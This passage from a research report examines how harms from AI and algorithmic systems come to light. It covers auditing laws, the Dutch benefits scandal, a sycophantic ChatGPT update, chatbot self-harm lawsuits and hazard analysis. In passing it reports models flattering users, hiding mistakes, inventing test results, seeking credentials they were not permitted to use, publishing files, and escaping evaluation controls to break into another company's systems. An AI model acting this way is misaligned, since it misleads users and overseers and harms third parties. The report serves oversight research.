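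Commercial interest also helps explain which topics get attention. Interviewees said that companies worry about toxic output because it can embarrass them and their business customers, while bias and unequal performance threaten their reputation less. One said that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are compulsory. Ten interviews cannot establish how common these motives are, and the researchers had trouble recruiting outside Europe and North America. But the accounts fit the scores, in which sensitive content was the most consistently covered topic.

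A company that publishes bad results also takes a risk that a competitor avoids by publishing nothing. Reuel and colleagues therefore recommend legal protection for developers who report in good faith, along with standard templates. They warn that pressure to fill the gaps could lead to superficial reporting, and that new requirements would burden small developers most.

### Who can see what

Even an evaluator with every reason to look may lack the necessary records, because no single party usually holds all of them.

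| Party | Can usually see | Often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training records and test results | How customers act on its output, and what happens to the people affected |
| Deployer | Its own decisions and staff procedures | How the supplier's product works and how the supplier tested it |
| Outside researcher | Public outputs, published documents and data from volunteers | The internal records of both |

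At the hiring service in Barcelona, for example, the supplier withheld its matching method from the agency. Developers can face the same problem with their own suppliers. One developer interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said that some companies that rent out computing power won't give the postcode of their data centre, which a developer needs to estimate emissions.

Outsiders can often test a model for bias without the developer's help, but for other subjects they depend on what the developer discloses. They cannot learn from a chatbot's answers how many people labelled its training data, in which countries, or for what pay. Only 8% of developers' release reports mentioned this work, and outside evaluations hardly covered it.

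Birhane and colleagues call anyone who has a contract with the audited company an internal auditor, even if they work for a separate firm. The contract can give these auditors access to the company's records, but the company usually chooses and pays them, and often keeps their findings confidential. External auditors have no contract, so they can choose their own targets and publish what they find, but they struggle to get information and risk retaliation from the company.

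External auditors have found some ways around this. Journalists collect data from volunteers or copy it from websites, and campaigners file requests for public records. Foxglove, a UK legal non-profit, has used legal pressure to make the government disclose secret contracts with technology companies. These methods work better against public bodies than private ones, because a company has no general duty to answer a stranger's request for its records.

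### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require companies to commission audits of commercial hiring software and publish the reports. Under Local Law 144, employers that use an automated tool to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and gender bias. They must also tell applicants about the tool.

The required audit can uncover a hazard, but it does not have to cover age, which explained most of the differences between groups in Bone and colleagues' experiment on ten language models. It also covers one tool at a time, so it would not reveal that the same applicants were failing everywhere. As Galdón-Clavell points out, the law does not require anyone to examine the rest of the hiring process.

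For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check how 391 employers had responded to the law. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). The compliance rate cannot be calculated from these figures because nobody outside the companies knew how many of the 391 used a tool that the law covers. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no published report or notice broke the law or had nothing to report.

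The audits that employers do post may also be unrepresentative. According to Galdón-Clavell, nearly all of them reported passing ratios. The researchers quoted by Consumer Reports thought employers were more likely to post favourable audits and withhold the rest. A company's lawyers may reasonably advise that ignoring the law is less risky than publishing evidence that rejected applicants could use in court. If so, the duty to publish discourages disclosure in the cases where applicants most need it.

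Some of the missing reports have a more favourable explanation. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had avoided automated tools because of the law, even without enforcement. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly those employers chose people by other means, which the law does not require them to check.

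For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law and concluded that it had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because its key terms were unclear.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, also criticised the city's enforcement of the law, calling it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance checks among the reasons. According to the compliance website RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team found 17 potential violations in a review of 32 companies, where the city's own department had found one. A potential violation may be only a missing document, so these figures show how little the department was detecting but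 don't measure how many applicants suffered discrimination.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement would produce more published audits, but they would still be audits of race and gender ratios. The city also has trouble keeping track of its own AI tools. According to a later audit by the Comptroller, reported in City & State (2026), it relies on its agencies to self-report the tools they use.

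### Impact assessments under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some deployers to consider the setting in which an AI system is used as well as the system itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, they must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy a system that the Act classes as high-risk because of its use. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover systems for managing critical infrastructure.

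According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.27*, the assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, which groups of people the system could affect and what specific harm they might suffer. It must also set out how staff will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs. The deployer then notifies the regulator of the results.

This is much broader than Local Law 144, but fewer organisations have to do it. Barcelona's employment agency, as a public body, would have to assess a hiring system that the Act covers. A private employer using the same system to fill its own vacancies generally would not, although the Act classes hiring as a high-risk use. The duty also would not normally cover a general-purpose chatbot that people consult about loneliness.

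The deployer also assesses itself, before anyone has used the system in that setting. An agency that doesn't know how its supplier ranks people will struggle to predict the effects. The Act has separate rules on monitoring systems and reporting serious incidents after release.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, along with most other rules for high-risk uses, to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reason is that technical standards were late and member states had not set up the necessary authorities, which would have made compliance unduly expensive.

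The rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A bank could therefore keep using an older credit model without ever assessing its effect on people's rights. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system can also keep selling the same design under the exemption.

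Civil-society groups objected to the delay. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* predicts that suppliers will rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline. The exemption gives them a reason to, though it is too early to know whether they will. Waiting for standards may improve the assessments, but in the meantime people affected by these systems lose a protection that the original law would have given them.

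The amendments also make the assessment easier. Deployers may reuse parts of the data protection assessment that many of them already have to write, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire, including through an automated tool. This should help a small council with no specialist staff. But a busy official may answer only the questions on the form and never ask local people what else might go wrong.

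A less noticed change could help assessors find discrimination. To check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, an organisation needs data on people's ethnicity, which European data protection law classes as especially sensitive. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, and the European Union has now extended this permission to deployers and to developers of other AI systems and models. They may use the data only when less sensitive data would not be enough, and they must delete it afterwards. The new article expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

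### Audits of the largest platforms

Of these laws, the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring companies to look for harm to society as a whole. The largest online platforms and search engines must assess the systemic risks they pose, including risks to democratic debate, public health, children and users' well-being. They must also have an independent firm audit their compliance every year.

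Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, studied four reports from the first round of audits, which appeared in late 2024. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG had audited TikTok. The researchers compared how the auditors had checked three specific duties:

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
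| Let users change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in separating minors from adults, without figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Left age checks unexamined because of an EU investigation |
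| Target no ads using sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility | Tested a filter for prohibited keywords |

These checks mostly test whether a control exists. The test used for Facebook and Instagram would not catch a 12-year-old who claims to be 19. A keyword filter may stop an advertiser from naming an illness, but the platform could still infer from people's behaviour who has it. The auditors were following a standard that grew out of financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. But recommendation systems keep changing as they learn from new data.

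Auditors who rely on a platform's own explanations can also be misled. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the reasons TikTok gives for its recommendations. Researchers set up accounts that never posted comments, yet TikTok said that 34% of the videos they saw were recommended because "you commented on similar videos".

Auditors also appear to have an incentive to sound confident. KPMG admitted that it lacked evidence about TikTok's recommendations and reached a negative conclusion, while EY reached a positive one about YouTube's treatment of minors without publishing any figures. Platforms pay for these audits and might well notice the difference when they choose next year's auditor. Employers in New York face a similar incentive when they decide whether to post an unfavourable report.

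The study covers only the public reports, which omit confidential annexes that may describe more thorough tests. The audits were also the first under a new law. Solarova and colleagues did not examine how the auditors judged the platforms' assessments of systemic risk. Their findings concern narrower duties that are easier to test, so they give some reason to doubt the audits of broader duties but are not direct evidence about them.

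They recommend adding tests with fake accounts, like those in the study of Google's ads. An auditor could make some accounts behave like teenagers, for example, and record which ads they receive. This would check the platform's behaviour directly instead of relying on the company's description of it.

The quality of these audits will soon matter for chatbots too. The 2026 amendments make the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the first step in assessing any AI system that is part of a very large platform or search engine, or counts as one itself. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards, but if the audits still mainly check that controls exist, it will begin with little information about how the chatbot affects its users.

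## How did known harms come to light, and are technical failures found sooner?

When auditors check only that controls exist, harms must be discovered some other way. Inquiry reports, court filings and company statements contain enough dates to reconstruct how harms were discovered in four well-known cases: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm, and sexualised images that people made with the chatbot Grok.

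Detection lag ends when someone able to act recognises the harm. That person may still do nothing, so it helps to also measure response lag, the time from recognition to remedy.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96% for low-income households, and works out the exact entitlement later. For years, if the tax authority department running the scheme found an error such as a missing signature, it reclaimed the whole year's benefit, although the parents had already spent the money on childcare. This "all or nothing" rule hit the poorest families hardest because they had received the most. If staff blamed a debt on malice or gross negligence, the parents had to repay it in 24 equal instalments whatever their income, and those who couldn't pay risked losing their cars or homes.

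In 2013, the department also adopted a risk classification model to flag suspicious applications. The model was trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications and scored new ones on several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), staff could not see what had produced a score, and the tax authority had not assessed the human rights risks before using the model.

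The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, documents a long series of warnings about the harsh recoveries:

- In 2009, the government's lawyer advised the department to judge each case on its merits and saw room for reducing a benefit in proportion to the error. The department chose to reclaim everything, which the lawyer had called "arguable".
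- In late 2012, officials advised the junior finance minister, Frans Weekers, not to reclaim several years of benefits from one group of parents, because the consequences would be severe. They reversed this advice after the highest administrative court upheld full recovery, and Weekers accepted it.
- In 2013, officials at the social affairs ministry called full repayment a harsh penalty for parents who had not known the rules. Affected parents wrote to the minister that winter and the following summer.
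- In 2015, senior tax officials noted as an action point the "dilemma" that checks on whole groups would catch innocent parents. The item stayed on their list for a long time and then disappeared, and the inquiry could not find out what had happened to it.

The clearest warning concerned the CAF 11 case. In 2014, the department had stopped the benefits of a few hundred families who used the same childminder agency, although investigators found no evidence of fraud at the agency. A manager later asked an official named Palmen to review the case. On 13 March 2017, she wrote that the department had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents, some of whom had waited two years for an answer to their objections. The management team discussed her memo the next day, but only as a question of process, and nobody passed it on to the junior minister, Eric Wiebes. In August, the National Ombudsman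 also recommended compensation. The following month, Wiebes told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later described as idiotic.

Wiebes and his successor, Menno Snel, both treated CAF 11 as an isolated case. In June 2019, questions from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws led the ministry to re-examine it. Snel learned that a single missing document had been enough to make parents repay several years of benefits, and over the summer he learned of similar cases. The government abolished the all-or-nothing rule on 25 December 2019. Parliament received Palmen's full memo only a year later.

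The false accusations attracted public attention in 2018, but the Dutch Data Protection Authority did not establish until July 2020 that the risk model had used nationality in a discriminatory way, from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The Associated Press' *Dutch watchdog* (2020) reported that the authority's chairman called the whole system discriminatory in both design and use. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million, partly because the department had kept storing Dutch citizens' second nationalities until June 2020 without a lawful basis.

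Officials therefore confirmed the technical hazard about two years after the public learned of the social harm. The hazard should have been easier to find than the harm, because citizenship was on the list of indicators and an auditor with outside-the-box access could have seen it there without running any tests.

It is hard to say how much of the harm came from the model. The recovery rules would have ruined families however the department had selected them, and the CAF 11 families came under suspicion through a fraud team's investigation of their childminder agency. Amnesty International describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. The government replied that the Data Protection Authority had not shown that staff ended anyone's benefits because of nationality. Amnesty answers that singling people out for checks partly because of their nationality is already discrimination.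 This seems right, and being singled out was dangerous because the recovery rules could then ruin a family.

The state has also struggled to work out whom it harmed. From 2012 to 2019, between 25,000 and 35,000 people were labelled as having acted with malice or gross negligence, and a random check found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by later standards. But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that a newspaper investigation found the finance ministry had paid €30,000 or more to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. Officials had also warned against these payments.

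### A ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests concentrated on malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, and some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. A small group of ordinary users then tried it and seemed to like it. No test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI decided to launch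 because of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' unease.

The problem apparently came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial with ordinary users was poorly suited to detecting this because it also relied on ratings and preferences, and people who enjoy flattery will reward it in training and approve of it in the trial.

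The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, at most three days after it began, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's flattering model update is a counterexample to the claim that problems in use always take a long time to find. The flattery was visible in ordinary replies to a huge number of people, and the company that received their complaints could also fix the model. OpenAI quickly detected this hazard, but it published no estimate of the resulting harm, such as how many people quarrelled with someone or made a rash decision because of the update. If the flattery had increased gradually over several updates, users might not have noticed it.

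### Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

Families have usually been the first to discover conversations about self-harm, often only after a death. The first widely reported lawsuit was filed against Character.AI in October 2024, over the death of a 14-year-old that February. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died in April sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleged that the company's software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm content. If that is correct, OpenAI had a record of the danger well before anyone who could help him saw the messages. The company already knew about the general risk and had been training its models to handle it since early 2023, but the safeguards weakened in long conversations.

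The litigation has grown quickly since then. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers one mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents such families, announced three more suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI by 1 December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes the San Francisco proceedings as a test of whether the law can hold a developer responsible.

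Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general also sued the company on 14 October 2026. The states filed separately, but they share the same lawyers and much of the text is identical, so the suits are hardly eight independent assessments of the evidence. Many of the accusations resemble those made against Meta in earlier cases, which it settled in August.

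All these claims are still allegations, and the number of suits depends on publicity and on which families find a lawyer. Saved conversations give courts better evidence than they have for most social harms, because they record exactly what the chatbot wrote and when, but they cannot show whether the person would still have died without the chatbot.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, the social network X began letting users edit pictures in other people's posts with Grok, a chatbot made by X's parent company, xAI. Within days, people were using it to alter pictures of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothing. The women were often the first to notice, since the images appeared publicly in replies to their posts.

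News organisations began covering the story in the first days of January 2026. X restricted image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, and the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people in this way, but reporters still found gaps in the restriction afterwards.

Little is public about what xAI tested before it released the editing feature, but it had a warning in August 2025, when a journalist at *The Verge* reported that the "spicy" setting of Grok's video tool had produced topless footage of a famous singer without any request for nudity. People detected the harm quickly in January because the images were public and their meaning was obvious. The more serious failure was not preventing the images in the months before.

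The table compares the four cases, using the CAF 11 families for the Dutch scandal.

| | Dutch benefits | ChatGPT update | Chatbots and self-harm | Grok images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | No assessment of human rights risks | Several, but none for sycophancy | Answers to questions about suicide | Little is public |
| First to notice | Parents and their lawyer | Some of OpenAI's testers | Families | Women in the pictures |
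| First recorded warning | 2009 about the rule; March 2017 memo about these families | Shortly before launch | Risk known by early 2023 | August 2025, about a related tool |
| Public learned | August 2017, widely from 2018 | Within days of launch | October 2024 (Character.AI); August 2025 (OpenAI) | Early January 2026 |
| Remedy | December 2019 | 27–29 April 2025 | Partial; cases continue | Partial, from 9 January 2026 |
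| Detection lag | At least 2½ years | At most 3 days | Unknown; about 4 months from death to suit in the August 2025 case | Days |
| Response lag | 2 years 9 months | 1 to 2 days | Still open | About 2 weeks |

The Dutch detection lag is calculated on the assumption that recognition came with Palmen's memo. But officials had warned ministers about the same rule in earlier cases, before the CAF 11 families lost their benefits. If those warnings count as recognition, there was no detection lag for these families and the entire delay was in the response.

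### Unforeseeable, untested or ignored

A harm can go unaddressed because nobody could have foreseen it, because people foresaw it but did not test for it, or because they knew about it and did not act. Each case needs a different remedy. Better tests would not have helped the Dutch parents much, because the department already had reports of what was happening to them.

The ChatGPT update mostly fits the second explanation, because OpenAI knew about sycophancy but had no launch test for it. The self-harm cases are similar in that OpenAI had tested for the general risk, but its safeguards failed in ordinary use. The public warning about Grok makes it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but without xAI's internal records it is unclear whether the company failed to test or decided to accept the risk.

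Kroll and colleagues argue that harm generally comes from failing to act on known risks. They identify recurring causes in industrial and financial disasters, including incentives that favour growth, constant time pressure and a reluctance to hear bad news. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, the risk department ran a stress test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

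The Dutch case closely matches this account. The benefits department had received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recovered the same amount every year by reducing incorrect awards, so it had a financial reason to keep finding errors. Several ministers told the inquiry that information had not reached them through what two of them called a "layer of loam". *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the Dutch House of Representatives' report of a second inquiry, also criticises the administrative courts for failing to protect people even though they knew how devastating the policy was.

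Kroll and colleagues also explain why appointing an internal critic may not help. Critics need access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Without these, the organisation appears to scrutinise its work but the risk stays the same. Palmen and OpenAI's testers had been asked for their opinions but could not stop anything. After the update, OpenAI promised that concerns like those its testers raised could block a launch even when the metrics were good, which would give testers roughly the influence that Kroll and colleagues say critics need.

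One of their own examples, the hospital algorithm that used medical costs to represent medical need, fits the thesis less well. Its developers were worried about bias but did not realise that their choice of cost concealed it. An appropriate test would have helped them.

Hindsight is a more general problem. Investigators start from a disaster and search the files for warnings, which they often find because large organisations produce so many. Suppose an industry runs 200 projects and 10 end in disaster. Someone had written a warning in 9 of those 10, so it looks as though the managers ignored an obvious danger. But suppose 114 of the 190 projects that went well also had warnings. Then only 9 of the 123 projects with warnings, or about 7%, ended in disaster. Stopping all 123 could have caused large losses, because most of them went well.

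This objection somewhat weakens the criticism of OpenAI. A remark that a model feels slightly off is vague, and testers may well have made similar remarks about updates that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI has not published how often that happens. But delaying a routine update for a week to investigate would have caused little disruption.

The objection is much weaker in the Dutch case. Palmen was describing damage that identifiable families had already suffered, and her managers could have checked this by reading the files. Dutch News' *Renske Leijten* (2020) reports that Leijten, a member of the inquiry committee, thought the scandal happened in plain sight, because ordinary civil servants knew what the policy was doing to parents and nobody heeded their warnings. Leijten had campaigned for the families and was not neutral, but the documents support her on this point.

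Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume that people act in good faith on the information they have, and add that designers who foresee a failure usually prevent it in the design. Both points are hard to reconcile with the claim that the risks were well known, unless one group knew about them and a different group made the decisions. In the CAF 11 case, not knowing partly excuses the junior ministers, because nobody showed them the memo, although they could have asked whether other families had been treated the same way. The management team doesn't have that excuse because it had read the memo.

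None of the four cases clearly supports the claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The closest is OpenAI's statement that a year earlier it had not seen people use ChatGPT so much for deeply personal advice. But inquiries and lawsuits tend to concentrate on cases where somebody seems to be at fault. A harm that nobody could have foreseen is less likely to lead to either, so the lack of a clear example here is only weak evidence that such harms are rare.

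### Technical failures that surfaced late

A fair comparison also needs failures that look technical. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, or put files on public websites, among other things. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the earliest dated from the previous October. The public therefore learned of it after about eleven months, later than it learned of the problems with the ChatGPT update or the Grok images.

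However, the date an incident was disclosed doesn't show when it was detected. OpenAI may have known about some of the incidents for months before announcing them, and engineers may have fixed the underlying fault quickly. To calculate how long detection took, outsiders would need to know when someone first recognised each incident, and companies rarely publish that date.

Some failures seem to have gone unnoticed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped the controls on a security evaluation and broke into another AI company's systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Similarly, Dutch officials found other cases like CAF 11 once they finally looked for them. Both times, the evidence was probably already in the organisations' records.

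Whether these incidents count as technical is debatable, because people decided what the models could reach and were responsible for watching them. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that it lacked sufficient security controls and that its models' abilities had grown faster than it expected. Many security experts believe that basic precautions would have prevented many such incidents. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 exercise reached real organisations only because staff had left internet access on. Detailed accounts of the exercise appeared in October.

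It is more informative to classify a failure by which change would have prevented the harm than by whether it involved a human decision. Someone always decides to switch the system on, so the second test would make every failure "socio-technical" and the comparison meaningless. In the institute's exercise, cutting off the internet would have protected outsiders, and so would a model that stayed within its instructions. In the Dutch scandal, a perfectly fair risk model would have spread the checks more evenly across nationalities, but the families it selected would still have faced the same ruinous rules. Changing the model was enough to reverse the ChatGPT update. By this measure, the update was closer to a technical failure than to the Dutch scandal, even though it endangered users' relationships and mental health.

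In these cases, how quickly a failure was found depended more on who could see it than on whether it was technical. Millions of people could see ChatGPT's flattery or a public image on X. An agent's misconduct may be visible only to employees who read its logs, and a family's debt only to the family and an office that has little reason to check. This explanation fits both the failures found quickly and those found slowly, but six or seven cases are too few to establish a rule.

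A better argument that technical failures surface sooner is that developers find many of them before release. For example, Anthropic caught invented test results in an early version of Mythos 5.1. The system cards describe far fewer early findings about effects on people or institutions. That difference is real, but it partly reflects where developers choose to look. Anyone who checked before launch could also have found several of the social hazards described above, including the citizenship indicator.

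### Why incident databases cannot settle the question

The AI Incident Database, a public index of harms and near-harms involving AI, had nearly 1,700 numbered incidents by September 2026. Its entries rely heavily on news coverage, so the sample reflects what becomes news as much as what goes wrong.

The five latest reports on its front page that month illustrate this. One concerned an AI tool for writing medical notes that falsely recorded that a patient used illegal drugs. The other four came to light through arrests, a guilty plea or a criminal trial. Police and prosecutors produce documents and events that journalists can report. When several employers' software rejects the same applicant on one day, journalists have no such documents or events to report, and the applicant may never learn what happened.

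The dates in the database can also mislead. One of the five reports was about a Kansas police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track his estranged wife. A local television station covered his arrest in October 2022, but the database lists the report under September 2026. An analyst who took the later date as the date of discovery would overstate the lag by almost four years. Another report concerned a knife attack in Zurich in October 2024. The database added it nearly two years later, citing coverage of an indictment that described how the attacker had used ChatGPT in his planning. The attack was public knowledge immediately, but the role of AI took time to emerge.

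Incident databases don't include harms that were prevented. A hospital that rejects a diagnostic tool after a trial on its own wards, or a developer that removes a fault before release, has no incident to report. The missing cases are those in which the problem was found soonest, so the databases make detection look slower than it is. This affects both technical and social failures, and nobody knows which it affects more.

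Slow discoveries distort the figures in the opposite direction, making detection look faster than it is. Suppose half of all harms take one month to discover and the other half take 48 months, for an average lag of 24.5 months. A researcher who studies only systems launched in the past two years will find only the fast half and record an average lag of one month. This is a particular concern with chatbots, which most people have used for at most four years.

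Some harms are hard to record as incidents. The Dutch scandal could be recorded as one incident or tens of thousands. A rise in loneliness across millions of users has no date, no single victim and perhaps no news story. Matias and Zhang note that there are no agreed standards for what counts as an AI incident, and that some organisations have an incentive to avoid reporting. They add that developers cannot easily observe how people use models that anyone can download and run, so most of that use is also missing from the records.

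No published study appears to have used the same method to measure how long technical and social failures go undetected. A researcher would have to choose systems at launch, before anyone knew which would cause trouble, and track their faults for years, including any that were quietly fixed. The researcher would also need a comparable starting point for each harm. A log can record the minute an agent uploaded a file to a public website, but no equivalent record shows when a user became dependent on a chatbot.

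## Can social harms be found earlier?

Without records of when harms began, nobody can calculate exactly how much earlier a new method would find them. But we can still compare the main proposals by how early each could give a warning, and by the evidence that it would.

| Proposal | Earliest possible warning | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | During design | Case studies, some of them in hindsight |
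| Staged release | While few people have the system | Statistical theory and experience with product updates |
| Analysis of conversation logs | Days after release | Companies' own publications |
| Pooled individual reports | After tens to thousands of reports | Replays of old data and simulations |
| Mining of public complaints | Days after people start posting | One large study of past posts |
| Legal duties to report | After a serious incident | Too new to judge |

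### Hazard analysis before release

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method from safety engineering that works backward from the outcomes people want to avoid. Nancy Leveson, who wrote *Engineering a Safer World*, developed it with John Thomas, and engineers have mostly used it on systems such as aircraft and nuclear power plants. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps:

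1. **Name the losses and hazards.** A loss is a violation of something that a person or group values. The analyst also draws a boundary around the parts of the system that the organisation can control.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who or what directs each activity, and what feedback comes back.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** An action can be unsafe because someone takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time or continues it for the wrong length of time.
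4. **Work out how each unsafe action could come about.** Common causes include missing feedback and mistaken beliefs. The analyst then writes safety requirements to prevent them.

Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, applied a form of STPA to a model that the city of Rotterdam had used to select people on social assistance for fraud investigations. The model scored people on 315 features, and in 2019 the city used it to launch 22% of these investigations. The analysis produced five hazardous scenarios, and the table shows the steps for one of them.

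| Step | Rotterdam's fraud model |
|---|---|
| Loss | Someone entitled to assistance goes through needless investigations and may lose income meanwhile |
| Hazard | The city keeps investigating people it has already cleared |
| Control structure | The model scores recipients, one team uses the scores to select people, and another team investigates them |
| Unsafe control action | The first team selects someone whom a recent investigation cleared |
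| How it could happen | The person's circumstances have hardly changed, so the model gives the same high score despite the "no fraud" result |
| Safeguard | Before selecting anyone, staff check how often the city has investigated them and what it found |

The city did investigate some people several times while it was using the model. The safeguard is a rule for staff and needs no change to the model. In other scenarios, recipients did not learn that a model had selected them, or complaints arrived late because people who live on benefits are reluctant to complain. Buszydlik and colleagues concluded that even ideal tools for explaining the model's decisions could reasonably reduce only two of the five hazards.

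Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, used STPA on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. They found a feedback loop in which the tax authority put suspected people on a monitoring list, checked them more closely because they were on it, and trained its risk models on data from the list. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years. They also found a dangerous misunderstanding about a checkbox labelled "1x1". Staff ticked it when a case needed further assessment, but debt collectors believed it marked proven fraud and refused the people concerned a personal payment plan.

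Both Dutch studies looked back at systems that were already notorious. An analyst who has read an inquiry report already knows what went wrong, so these studies don't show that anyone would have found the same hazards beforehand. Rismani and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence because two of their three cases, a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies and an automated insulin system, were still in development. The third case was artists' use of image generators. The analysis found plausible hazards, such as doctors misunderstanding an alarm and ordering the wrong test, but the study did not follow the systems to see which hazards led to harm. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* describes another trial of STPA, on two machine learning systems, with special attention to social and ethical risks.

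A more convincing study would have analysts record their predictions before launch, then count how many harms they had foreseen and how many predicted harms did not occur. False alarms matter because a careful analyst can list many hazards, and an organisation that cannot rank them may ignore them all.

The method also takes a lot of skilled work. For the insulin system, Rismani's team met two researchers every month for eight months, and for the image generators it held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls STPA labour-intensive and proposes using language models to help. That effort seems reasonable for systems that can take away someone's income. At the end of 2024, the Dutch national register listed 28 algorithms for detecting welfare fraud, and analysing each one once would be a modest project for a government.

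General-purpose chatbots are harder to analyze with STPA because people use them for so many things, and analysts cannot trace the hazards of a use they have not thought of. Even with the image generators, Rismani and colleagues had to limit the analysis to making and publishing a particular kind of output, because "use" in general was too vague. STPA can give the earliest warning of all, but mainly for systems with a known purpose.

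The results of a hazard analysis remain useful after launch. According to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), analysts can apply the steps at any stage of development and turn the results into test cases, staff training or periodic audits. Any hazard that the designers cannot remove is also an obvious one to monitor when people first use the system.

### Staged release with stopping rules

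In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and extends it only if certain measures stay within limits. A stopping rule states in advance which results will stop the release. If the developer chooses the first users at random, the users still on the old version can serve as a comparison group.

Testing an update on a small share of users before releasing it to everyone can reveal harms that quickly produce measurable signs. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Suppose an update would raise this to 0.20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change in a week, the developer would need to compare about 110,000 people who received the update with the same number who didn't. Each group would be about one in 7,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.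 About 55 more people would show these signs in the group that received the update, compared with 400,000 more if everyone received it at once.

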